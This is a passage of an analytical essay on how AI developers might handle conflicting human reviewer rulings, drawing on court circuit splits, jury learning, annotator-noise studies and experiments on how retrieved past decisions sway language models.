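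The argument from mistakes is limited, because separate rulings don't reduce the average number of mistakes unless people compare them. Suppose eleven clinics face a question that has a correct answer, and each clinic's reviewer independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. If the first ruling binds all eleven, there is a 40 percent chance that every clinic is wrong, so 4.4 clinics are wrong on average. If each clinic rules for itself, the average is still 4.4, but the chance that all eleven are wrong is only about 1 in 24,000, and people can compare the rulings. If every clinic then adopts the majority's answer, they are right about 75 percent of the time, like the eleven reviewers in the earlier example.

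### Percolation

American lawyers call this process percolation. A legal question passes through several courts of appeals before the Supreme Court decides it, in the hope that the answer improves along the way. In 1900, the Court gave one reason for allowing this. If every court had to follow the first one to decide a question, a careless ruling would gain weight with each later case, "until the whole country was tied down to an unsound principle".

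*Percolation's Value* (Coenen and Davis, 2021) describes how justices still rely on the idea. In 2019 the Court declined to decide a question about an Indiana abortion law because other courts of appeals had not yet considered it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought such waiting could lead to better-informed and more durable decisions. Some scholars add that the public has more reason to accept a result that different judges reached independently.

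William Rehnquist, later the chief justice, wrote in 1986 that percolation "makes very little sense in the legal world in which we live". He thought that many ambiguous statutes have no obviously correct reading, so the country needs a definitive answer more than a perfect one. Coenen and Davis think the benefits of percolation outweigh its drawbacks only under limited conditions. The justices would learn much of what lower courts could tell them from the parties, outside groups and commentators. If they want more opinions from lower-court judges, they could take the case at once and ask those judges directly.

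The eleven clinics could do the same by polling all their reviewers on the first day, but a poll collects only opinions. To find out whether patients stop writing to an assistant that passes on their secrets, some clinics have to let the assistant do so while others prevent it.

### Do courts learn from their splits?

*Twelve Sisters* (Shauku, 2018), a University of Alabama dissertation, tested whether percolation works as its defenders describe. It covers 151 splits in four areas of law that judges were still citing between 1998 and 2010. By the end of 2015, courts or Congress had resolved 46 of them. The others were 20 years old on average. The oldest, about the evidence courts may use to interpret union contracts, dated from 1962 and set the Ninth Circuit against seven other circuits.

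Shauku assumed that the Supreme Court needs at least two years to learn from a split and that waiting more than six adds disadvantages but little information. Only 6 of the 46 resolutions came within two to six years, while 17 came sooner and 23 later. The number of courts involved fitted the theory better, since three to seven circuits had taken a position in 31 of the 46.

Shauku then looked at which positions won and found little sign that the system learns from conflict. If it did, the position of a circuit that breaks with the others should usually prevail, because that circuit may have noticed something they missed. That position prevailed 52 percent of the time, and the position with the most circuits behind it prevailed 48 percent. Circuits with the most experience in a subject had no consistent advantage, and the justices' politics seemed to matter no less after a long split than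 after a short one.

The win rates are weak evidence, though. Even a Court that learned a great deal from splits might side with the majority in some cases and the lone dissenter in others, depending on their arguments, so that each won about half the time. With only 46 resolutions, a rate of 52 percent is also compatible with a true rate of about 38 to 66 percent. Earlier studies that Shauku reviews did find signs of learning. Justices were more likely to adopt a position that more circuits held, and circuits that knowingly disagreed with the others were almost twice as likely to win as those that did so unknowingly.

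The sample also favors long-lived splits, because it could not include one that began in 1985 and ended in 1990. But Beim and Rader traced splits from their beginnings and also found that most stay open. Percolation can't deliver its main benefit when nobody adopts the better answer nationally, no matter what individual judges have learned.

In 1990 Congress asked for a study of how much harm open splits do, and the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, gave the job to a law professor. *Unresolved Intercircuit Conflicts* (Hellman, 1991) reported on the study's first phase. Congress was concerned about costs to businesses that operate in several circuits, litigants who shop for favorable law, unfairness between litigants, and federal agencies that refuse to follow a circuit's rulings.

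Hellman found more unresolved splits between courts than people had suspected, but many did not last. Shauku describes a follow-up of 201 splits, in which courts or Congress had ended 62 and another 63 had ended because the issue no longer arose or the courts no longer disagreed. At most 50 of the rest had features that could make them intolerable. Shauku left out dormant splits and judged that 42 percent of the 151 studied were unresolved, potentially costly and legally significant. The two results are compatible because many splits end, but those that last can do harm for decades.

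Some evidence favors percolation more directly. US patent and trademark law use the same sentence to let courts award legal fees to the winner in exceptional cases. Since 1982 a single specialized court has heard patent appeals, while trademark appeals go to the regional circuits. The specialized court developed a rigid test, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2014. The regional circuits agreed less with one another, but their readings were closer to the one the Supreme Court adopted. This is one provision, and a specialized court may differ from a regional one in other ways, but defenders of percolation would have predicted the result.

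Frost defends unresolved splits even if nobody learns from them. When Congress writes an ambiguous statute, several readings may be equally reasonable. Judges usually live in the region they serve, so their reading is likely to suit people there, and a divided Congress may have left the question vague on purpose. Frost compares this to a doctrine that had courts accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, as long as the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 and held that every statute has a single best reading, which makes Frost's argument harder to make in American courts. The argument is easier to make for AI reviewers, who often have no such text to interpret.

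### Separate case law for separate communities

Chen and Zhang's case law grounding gives each community its own precedents. To find past cases that resemble a new one, software converts the text of each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the distance between lists. A person or a language model then picks the past cases that apply, and those determine the new decision.

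Chen and Zhang tested the method on 95 people, and it beat written guidelines in four of the five groups. Retrieving more past cases raised accuracy further for most groups.

Under this method, a community's rulings govern only the cases that arise in it. If a comment appears in one Reddit community, it doesn't matter that another community would have removed it. Legal databases record each case's jurisdiction, but a search by text similarity could return a close match from any community, so the developer has to keep the communities' case bases separate.

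Communities also disagree internally, and separate case bases would give a minority within the addiction clinic no more say than before.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) goes further and models each person separately instead of merging people's labels by majority vote. It trains a model to predict how each annotator in a data set would rate an online comment none of them had seen, much as a film site predicts each viewer's rating.

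The user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups. The software draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median result. It can also report how many juries of the same makeup would have decided otherwise, and find the smallest change in makeup that would reverse the decision.

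Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many nonbinary members as would be expected from a large existing data set, and using these juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. The model that predicted each juror's rating was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone.

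In the clinic, suppose 80 percent of nurses and 30 percent of patients would want the assistant to pass on a message like the fourth patient's. A jury of two nurses and one patient would vote to tell the doctor 74 percent of the time, while a jury of two patients and one nurse would do so 43 percent of the time. Nurses and patients hold the same opinions in both cases, so the verdict depends on how many of each are on the jury.

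Jury learning therefore gives the final say to the person who composes the jury. This improves on a majority that nobody chose, because others can inspect the jury's makeup and object to it. But a manager who wants the assistant to tell can seat more nurses. Gordon and colleagues recognize this, and describe the method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". The jurors' verdicts are also predictions, so the nurse whose vote settles the matter has never read the message and can't explain the decision to the patient.

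Fixing the jury's makeup by subject in advance would limit the manager's freedom. Gordon and colleagues suggest drawing jurors from religious groups when a comment is about religion. A clinic could likewise reserve seats for people who have been through addiction treatment when a message is about drugs.

### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on reasons

Both methods serve what researchers call pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI systems that leave room for people with different values. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) approaches this aim through law. It criticizes Anthropic's Collective Constitution, in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model. The majority's principles won even though substantial minorities disagreed, and the model was left to interpret those principles.

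Caputo borrows Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on the decision in a case but disagree about why it is right. In Caputo's proposal, a person endorses a principle such as fairness, a language model writes examples of the principle in use, and the person marks the ones that match what they meant. Researchers then look for cases where supporters of different principles give the same verdict. A model could learn those verdicts without anyone deciding whose principle is correct.

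A and B may well agree that the assistant should call for help if a patient reports taking an overdose an hour ago. A might say that life comes first, while B might say that hardly any patient would want the overdose kept secret. But the method can't settle the fourth patient's case, because there A and B disagree about the verdict. Caputo ran no experiments and leaves open how much weight different decisions should have as precedents, so the proposal doesn't determine whose ruling governs when verdicts conflict.

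### When an act affects several communities

One online community can remove a comment while another leaves a similar one up without much trouble. But some acts affect several communities at once. In law, the usual example is a company that operates in several circuits. Frost replies that most of the unresolved splits Hellman studied would not affect such companies, and that a company can usually comply with every circuit by following the strictest one. Frost concedes that the strictest circuit then controls what companies do everywhere.

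The clinics can't always use this solution, because A's ruling may require what B's forbids. (If A and D meant only that telling the doctor was acceptable, silence would satisfy all three rulings, so someone should ask them.) Suppose a patient sees the same doctor at both clinics. If B's clinic keeps a message private but A's clinic tells the doctor about the same problem, B's rule doesn't keep that problem private. The clinics need a common rule for shared patients, but they can keep different rules for everyone else.

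### Shopping for a ruling

People may also look for the community with the most permissive rulings. Lawyers call choosing a court this way forum shopping, and Frost thinks it is often harmless. Congress lets people choose among several courts for many lawsuits, so it presumably expects them to choose one that suits them. Forum shopping causes trouble when it puts one side at a disadvantage or floods one court with cases.

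People can shop among AI systems much more easily than among courts. They can usually file a lawsuit only in a place that has some connection to it, but a user may be able to change communities just by telling a chatbot that they belong to another one. The developer should therefore tie jurisdiction to something a user can't change from one message to the next, such as the clinic where a patient is registered. A patient who registers at B's clinic because it keeps secrets is doing nothing wrong, but if that patient is a bus driver who has blackouts, the passengers bear the risk of that choice.

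### Like cases treated unlike

A government commission complained in 1975 that circuit splits treat citizens unequally "solely because of differences in geography". Frost answers that Americans already accept this from their states. Texas executes people for crimes that carry no death penalty in Massachusetts. Courts also accept unequal treatment within a single state. Two passengers hurt in the same bus crash can bring identical claims before different juries, and one may win while the other gets nothing.

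Frost acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with states. State laws differ because voters in each state chose different legislatures, whereas nobody elects federal judges. Frost replies that Congress leaves gaps in statutes knowing that judges will fill them, and can amend a statute if it dislikes the result. Bennett (2023), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, objects that separate circuit law is impossible and undesirable, and that different law implies a different legal system.

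Bennett's point suggests that AI developers can more easily justify separate rulings if the communities are separate authorities, with their own members and some control over their own rules. The two clinics might qualify if their staff and patients had a say in the rulings. If a developer instead split one clinic's patients into two groups and gave each group a different reviewer, the difference in rulings would be arbitrary, as in Dworkin's example of an abortion law that depends on the year a woman was born.

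### The clinic's three rulings

Different rulings can coexist when the effects of an act stay mostly within one community and everyone can tell in advance which community's rulings cover a case. The original example meets neither condition, because A, B and D all rule for the same patients. If the clinic leaves the conflict standing, the assistant still has no ruling to follow when the fourth patient writes.

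The two-clinic version does better because registration determines which rulings apply, and the assistant's decision mostly affects the patient and that clinic's doctor. The clinics still need a common rule for patients registered at both and for cases that endanger other people, such as the bus driver's.

A single clinic could also let each patient set the rule by asking at registration whether the doctor may be told about serious risks. This would address much of B's worry, because patients would know what to expect before they wrote. It would address less of A's, since a patient who chose secrecy while calm might regret it in an emergency. The clinic would also need a default for patients who left the question blank, and its reviewers would disagree about that too.

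If two clinics keep different rules, they should set a date to compare results, so that their split doesn't run for decades as many splits between courts have. They could count the patients who stopped writing and those who came to harm that a doctor might have prevented. If A's clinic did better on both counts, B would have a strong reason to reconsider. If A's patients were safer but B's wrote more freely, the clinics would know more about the drawbacks of each rule but could still disagree about which are worse.

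## Whether reviewers disagree by mistake or by conviction

Comparing results would resolve the two clinics' disagreement only if one side had been mistaken. A single clinic with conflicting rulings also needs to know whether the conflict comes from mistakes or convictions.

Suppose the clinic shows the fourth patient's message to a hundred more reviewers, and 60 of them would tell the doctor. If all hundred share a standard and differ only because some made mistakes, the 40 are probably wrong, and Condorcet's theorem supports following the majority. But the 40 may consistently put confidentiality first. Then the result depends on how many such people the clinic happened to recruit, and a different hundred could reverse it without anyone making an error. Or the message may leave out how near the danger is, so that some reviewers imagined tonight and others imagined ten years away. More votes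 can't supply that fact, so the clinic would do better to find out what the reviewers assumed differently and ask the patient.

Some researchers have argued, without running new experiments, about which disagreements deserve respect. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from inattention or unclear instructions as noise that a better task can remove, and disagreement from personal beliefs as information worth keeping. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that developers should preserve legitimate variation whether or not it improves their models. They concede that such variation is hard to tell from error in practice. It helps to have one reviewer judge the same case twice, to compare reviewers across many shared cases, and to describe a case more clearly to see whether agreement rises.

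### Level, pattern and occasion

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein study judgments that vary when they should not, as when two judges give different sentences for the same crime, or one judge decides differently on Monday and Wednesday. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to radiation treatment, gives its two main formulas:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

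system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias is the error that judges share on average, and system noise is the total variation among their judgments of the same cases. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise arises because judges differ over which cases to treat harshly. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing circumstances such as fatigue.

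Suppose A and B score four old messages from 0 (telling the doctor was clearly wrong) to 10 (clearly right). Two months later they score the same messages again without seeing their first scores.

| Message | A, first | A, second | B, first | B, second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, drug use | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, drug use | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 3, heart trouble | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 4, heart trouble | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

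A's scores average 7 and B's average 5, so each reviewer is 1 point from the joint average of 6, and level noise² is 1. For message 1, A's two scores average 8, which is 3 points above the message's average of 5. A's general willingness to tell explains 1 of those points, and the other 2 reflect A's view of this kind of message. The same calculation gives a gap of 2 points, up or down, for each reviewer on every message, so the stable part of pattern noise² is 4. Finally, every score is 1 point from the reviewer's own average for that message, so occasion noise² is 1. The total is 1 + 4 + 1, or 6. (Real scores would not balance so neatly, and small samples need corrections.)

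Most of this disagreement is stable. A is more willing to tell the doctor about drug use, while B is more willing to tell the doctor about heart trouble. With only the first round of scores, the clinic would have found the same total and the same level noise, but it could not have divided the remaining 5 between lasting views and passing moods.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a slightly different formula, which adds up the difficulty of the case, the reviewer's stable tendency and the noise of the particular session. Difficulty is a useful addition because careful readers can disagree about, for example, what talks in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". But the formula has no term for a reviewer's stable view of one kind of case, which is the largest component for A and B.

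Calling all of this disagreement noise assumes that the judgments ought to be identical. B's reluctance to report drug use might come from a misunderstanding of the clinic's policy or from a concern that the policy ought to reflect, and the calculation gives the same result in either case.

### Judging the same case twice

Rulings are usually verdicts, without scores, but a similar calculation works. Suppose A would rule for telling in some case with probability a, and B with probability b. If A judges the case twice, independently, the two verdicts conflict with probability 2a(1 − a). A's verdict conflicts with B's with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average rate at which A and B contradict themselves from the rate at which they contradict each other leaves

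(a − b)².

Two reviewers with the same tendencies disagree with each other as often as they reverse their own verdicts. If A and B disagree on 30 percent of messages, and each reverses 12 percent of their own verdicts, then 12 of the 30 percentage points could come from slips and indecision. The other 18 come from stable differences.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently experts score the same work. Nine experts scored AI-generated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size, then rescored some of them about three months later. Only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, while 25 percent fell by one point and 37.5 percent rose by one. No score moved further, which suggests that the experts wavered around fairly stable views. Lin and colleagues don't state how many scores they compared, but all three percentages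 are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been very few.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had scored nearly the same thing more than once on a 100-point scale. PRISM contained 683 such pairs of scores for chatbot answers, and in 136 of them (20 percent) the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

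The researchers examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the exchange was word for word the same. They classified 25 (57 percent) as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no opinion to report. In 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out. They attributed four to confusion or carelessness and one to a real but unsettled view. They chose these cases because the scores differed, so the 57 percent can't be applied to human feedback in general. There is also less to have an opinion about in a greeting than in a patient's request for secrecy.

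Wording also affects ratings. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 281 pairs of scores, each pair given by one person to two requests with the same meaning. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of pairs and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

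If such errors were random, combining verdicts would cancel them out. But in PluriHarms, people who were less consistent than the median rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the requests. The researchers read this as evidence that inconsistency pushes verdicts toward leniency. Another possible explanation is that someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, a clinic that dismissed its least consistent reviewers might be dismissing its most lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent people would improve a trained model.

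Reviewers can pass a retest while answering different questions. One person may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A and B may disagree about which risks are serious. They could also repeat their verdicts next month, and their disagreement would then look like a clash of values.

### The same cases before many judges

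Court records rarely show how two judges would decide the same case, because an offender normally gets one sentence from one judge. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) therefore gave federal judges 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud, each describing seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. Interviewers met 264 judges in late 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them. It divides the variation in sentences among the facts of the case, the judge's overall severity, and interactions, which are mostly differences in how judges responded to particular facts.

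| Part of the sentence | Facts of the case | Judge's overall severity | Interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

Overall severity corresponds to level noise, and interactions correspond roughly to pattern noise. For prison terms, 11.7 of the 34 points came from judges' differing views of robbery and fraud, and 4.8 from their differing views of a criminal record. If all 34 points were random, each fact would account for only about 2.3. The differing views of robbery, fraud and past crimes were therefore probably real and stable, while the differences over the other facts, at 2.3 points or less, may be chance. For fines, differences in how judges reacted to the amount of money involved accounted for 36 points.

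Each judge also named the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases. A majority of the judges asked about a case chose the same goal in only four of the 16 cases. For a fraud by an older offender with no record, for example, 38 percent chose rehabilitation, 30 percent chose deterring other people and 26 percent chose deterring the offender. Reading the file more carefully would not resolve a disagreement about what punishment is for.

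The study is a limited guide to reviewers. Each judge sentenced each offender only once, so the interactions include any occasion noise. Clancy and colleagues concede that some of the disagreement might disappear if judges had more than seven facts, although earlier research suggested that people making such decisions rely on about five. The judges also worked before the federal sentencing guidelines, so they had more freedom than later judges.

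Random assignment also makes it possible to compare judges on real cases. If a court assigns asylum claims at random, each judge's claims should be about equally strong on average. Suppose one judge grants 30 percent of 400 claims and another grants 50 percent of a different 400. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so at least 20 claims in every hundred would probably have gone differently before the other judge. The real number could be much higher, because even two judges who both grant 40 percent might favor entirely different claimants. Comparing averages would not show this. A clinic that assigns messages at random can therefore detect level noise without extra reviews, but it needs several reviewers on the same messages to detect pattern noise.

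### Why people prefer different AI answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured disagreement in two data sets used to train chatbots. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if people disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs on which nobody felt strongly. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, and in 11 percent each answer had at least one rater who thought it was much better than the other. The figures for HelpSteer2 were 24 and 15 percent. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

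Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each data set and recorded what seemed to have caused the disagreement. One pair could have several causes. The table lists the most common causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
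| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' errors. That seems plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the original raters for their reasons or having them judge the pairs again. If one answer is long and the other short, length is an obvious explanation, but a rater who chose the short one might have picked the long one on another day. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with scores of 0.59 and 0.58.

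Much of this disagreement is also about style. People who want shorter answers can have them without affecting anyone's safety. The clinic's dispute is more like the pairs in which one answer complied with a request and the other refused. These made up only 5 percent of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 4 percent in HelpSteer2.

Some disagreements may come from making people choose only one answer. For *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants read answers to prompts on subjects such as language policy and religion. Three people judged each of 107 prompts and could mark any number of its three answers as acceptable. A majority accepted two or more answers for 79 percent of the prompts. The researchers argue that keeping only the top answer discards views that are valid within different cultural frames. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent,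 or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

The 79 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers. If they had chosen at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Some participants' written reasons suggest they thought about what they accepted, but nobody tested whether they would accept the same answers again.

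Still, participants accepted more than one answer 70 percent of the time, which would have been hidden if they had been asked to pick a single winner. Two people who accept both answers may pick different ones when they have to choose, and so appear to disagree. The clinic should therefore ask its reviewers separately whether telling was acceptable and whether silence was.

### When a clearer case would bring agreement

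Zhang and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the diverging pairs to unclear requests. For example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server's qualities, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Raters who preferred different answers may have agreed about what a good answer is and disagreed only about what the user wanted. Asking the user a follow-up question would probably have resolved the disagreement.

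Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, tested the effect of a simpler question. Six people judged the same content about everyday matters, such as camping and bad weather, both on a four-point scale and as true or false. The researchers converted the scale ratings to yes or no for comparison. Level noise was lower with true or false in three of the four topics, and for bad weather it fell from 0.16 to 0.05. Pattern noise hardly changed. A clearer scale seems to help when people use the numbers differently, but does little when they see particular cases differently.

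The same researchers had online workers judge whether 2,000 short sentences, such as "He drinks milk", were plausible. Five workers judged each sentence. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences, four agreed on 497, and the remaining 254 split three to two. If every worker had slipped at random about 9 percent of the time, just as many sentences would have been unanimous, but only about 7 percent would have split three to two, instead of the actual 13 percent. The disagreement was therefore concentrated on certain sentences. A clinic can make the same check. Disagreements spread evenly across messages suggest slips, while a concentration on a few messages suggests that those messages need another look.

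Unclear descriptions and different values can also combine to cause disagreement. According to the classification in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. If the March message didn't say how near the danger was, B might have assumed it was distant because B worries about betraying patients, while A would have assumed it was near. Stating the date would then bring their verdicts closer together without changing either's values.

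### Predicting the whole spread of opinion

If a model could predict that 60 percent of reviewers would favor telling and 40 percent would not, the assistant could at least identify the case as disputed. Ordinary reward models can't do this. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a pair of answers that strongly divided people as more divisive than a pair on which people agreed. Guessing would be right half the time. Models that give each answer a single score were right 40 to 49 percent of the time. Models trained to predict a range of scores did better, and the best reached 62 percent on MultiPref and 65 percent on HelpSteer2. That is still too unreliable to decide which messages go to a panel.

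Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small language models to state the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another. With the better model, their best method reduced the typical error from 35 to 28 percentage points, while a simple adjustment to the untrained model's confidence reduced it to 29. Part of the remaining error comes from estimating each split in preferences from only ten votes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, simulated the human voters by playing a different persona for each vote, so the experiment shows how well one model can predict votes simulated by another.

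Li and colleagues also found that training on 50,000 pairs with one label each worked better than training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The clinic should be wary of following this approach. Collecting one verdict per message may be the most efficient way to train a predictor, but it records no disagreement between reviewers and no reversals, so nobody can use it to find out why people differ.

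Even a perfect prediction that reviewers will split 60 to 40 would not show whether the 40 percent made a mistake or meant their answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes a statistical model that separates the answers a rater would consistently endorse from the rater's errors. The model assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate. The clinic would need to check that assumption with repeated judgments, since tired reviewers are probably less careful than fresh ones.

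### Settling the question for one set of rulings

The clinic could choose 40 old messages, including some that caused no dispute, and have A, B and D rule on all of them without discussion. With each ruling, they would mark which factors were present and whether the opposite course would also have been acceptable. Two months later they would rule on the same messages again, in a new order and with names and incidental details changed. The delay and changes are meant to keep reviewers from remembering their first rulings, which would make them look more consistent than they are and make the stable differences between them look larger.

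This produces 120 pairs of repeated verdicts. If the reviewers reverse themselves in 12 percent of them, the margin of error is about 6 points. If they contradict one another at about the same rate, the clinic can treat its conflicts mostly as slips and combine the verdicts. If they contradict one another much more often, it should look at where they do. Where they marked different factors, the case needs a clearer definition or a missing fact, which the clinic can add before asking for new verdicts.

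The remaining disagreement is stable and among people who see the same facts. It may still be a mistake if one side has misread a clinic policy. Showing B the policy would help to tell, because a reviewer who misread it would probably withdraw the ruling, while one who thinks the policy is wrong would not. The discussion studies described earlier suggest that B should see the other side's reasons without knowing who gave them.

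The clinic should check the reasons B gives against B's rulings. Lin and colleagues adjusted a language model to imitate each of their nine experts. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of the expert's background made the model's scores match the expert's less closely for seven experts and more closely for only one. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been explaining their decisions in hindsight. The model may also have used the criteria poorly, in which case this result would be weak evidence about the experts.

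Two matching verdicts are weak evidence that a ruling was deliberate, since someone tossing a coin would give the same answer twice half the time. To find out whether the March ruling was a slip, the clinic could write eight versions of the message, all with a serious risk, covering every combination of with or without the doctor's request, the patient's request for confidentiality and the threat to leave. B would rule on them over several weeks, mixed in with other work. If B chose to keep quiet in all four versions with a request for confidentiality and to tell the doctor in all four without one, coin tosses would have a 1 in 256 chance of producing that pattern, and the clinic could stop treating B's ruling as an accident.

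## Whether current models can carry out any of these rules

Even when the clinic knows that B meant the March ruling, its assistant still has to act on it. Each of the five responses to a conflict depends on the assistant applying its rule as stated. Voting requires it to count the rulings, and rank requires it to follow B regardless of how the rulings are worded or ordered. To ask, it must notice the conflict, and to use a reconciling principle, it must judge whether a difference between two cases matters. An assistant that serves one community must ignore the rulings of the others. Researchers have tested most of these abilities, though usually one at a time and often with conflicting instructions instead of rulings.

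*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a now-old OpenAI model, on a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The model's decisions depended strongly on whether the lower court had followed precedent, but not on how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Professional judges in the same experiment showed the opposite pattern.

### What past decisions do to the next one

Yao measured the effect of past decisions more precisely by changing their facts and their recorded outcomes separately. The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, such as Steam's rules on refunds for video games, and wrote 310 requests that might be close calls under them. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, their main model, approved in some but not all of four tries. For each, they wrote six versions with a few details changed, three that deserved approval under the policy and three that deserved denial.

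The model was then shown one of these sets of three past cases and decided the original request. The three recorded decisions were all APPROVE, all DENY, or missing. The table shows how often it approved the request over six tries per combination. With no past cases, it approved 55.1 percent of the time.

| Recorded decisions | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
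| --- | --- | --- |
| All APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 41.7 points on average. But when no decisions were shown, approval was 26.2 points lower after past cases whose facts deserved approval than after those whose facts deserved denial.

For example, one customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised co-op mode. The customer had played for three hours, and Steam guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when the three past cases were marked DENY, and in all six when the same cases were marked APPROVE.

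OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern on the public policies, with effects of 32.7 and 21.0 points. On invented policies, recorded decisions moved Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 by 30.9 points, but the researchers did not measure the effect of the facts there. When DeepSeek reasoned step by step before answering, the effect of recorded decisions on invented policies fell from 55 to 38 points. It also approved far fewer requests overall, which may explain part of the fall.

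The push from the facts may come from comparison. A customer who played for three hours looks like a worse case next to three customers who played for under two. When three people judged 40 of the requests from the policies alone, the push was about as large on the requests they would approve (24.6 points) as on those they would deny (23.3 points). A sensible correction would mainly affect requests that deserved denial.

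The table looks more reassuring in terms of the a fortiori test. The top right cell is roughly a weaker past request that won, and approval there was highest. The bottom left cell is roughly the reverse, a stronger past request that lost, and approval there was lowest. So DeepSeek responded most to the precedents that would bind it under the test. Even then it approved 73.6 percent of requests in one cell and 5.6 percent in the other, where a strict rule would give 100 and 0. (The researchers had told it to apply the written policy and gave it no rule for precedents, so these aren't failures to follow instructions.)

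The worry for the clinic is that the assistant's answer may depend on which rulings it sees. The fourth patient's message differs from each past case by a single factor, so all three are near-copies. If a text search returned only A's and D's rulings, the assistant would probably lean toward telling the doctor, and if it returned only B's, toward silence. A developer who shows the assistant a few similar rulings without choosing a rule for conflicts in effect lets the search results determine the answer. Less similar cases matter less. When the researchers showed DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points, which could be chance, while the facts still moved it by 22.

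The main experiment always showed three decisions that agreed with each other, so it doesn't measure the effect of a mixed set. The nearest evidence is a test in which the researchers reversed some decisions in a store of past cases, then had DeepSeek decide 34 requests with the closest matches shown alongside. Reversing a quarter of the stored decisions at random shifted its answers about 16 points toward the errors. When the reversed cases were the ones the search ranked highest, the shift was 42 points. A few contrary rulings can therefore have a large effect if they are the ones most like the new case.

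The researchers tried having a model decide each past case again from its facts and showing that decision in place of the stored one. Their four versions cut the 16-point shift by 31 to 50 percent, short of their 70 percent target. By a different score, which ignores the direction of the checking model's own mistakes, the method removed most of the damage. Either way, it suits a refund desk better than a clinic. A refund desk wants its records to match its written policy, but the clinic collects rulings for its reviewers' judgment. If a model decided B's case again, the clinic would lose the ruling it was trying to follow.

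### Counting

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tests whether a model's answer follows the majority of what it sees. If it did, one contrary example among many would make no difference. Jiao, Wang and Hu used tasks that a model can solve only by finding the rule behind a few worked examples, such as which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for, and then changed one example to follow a different rule.

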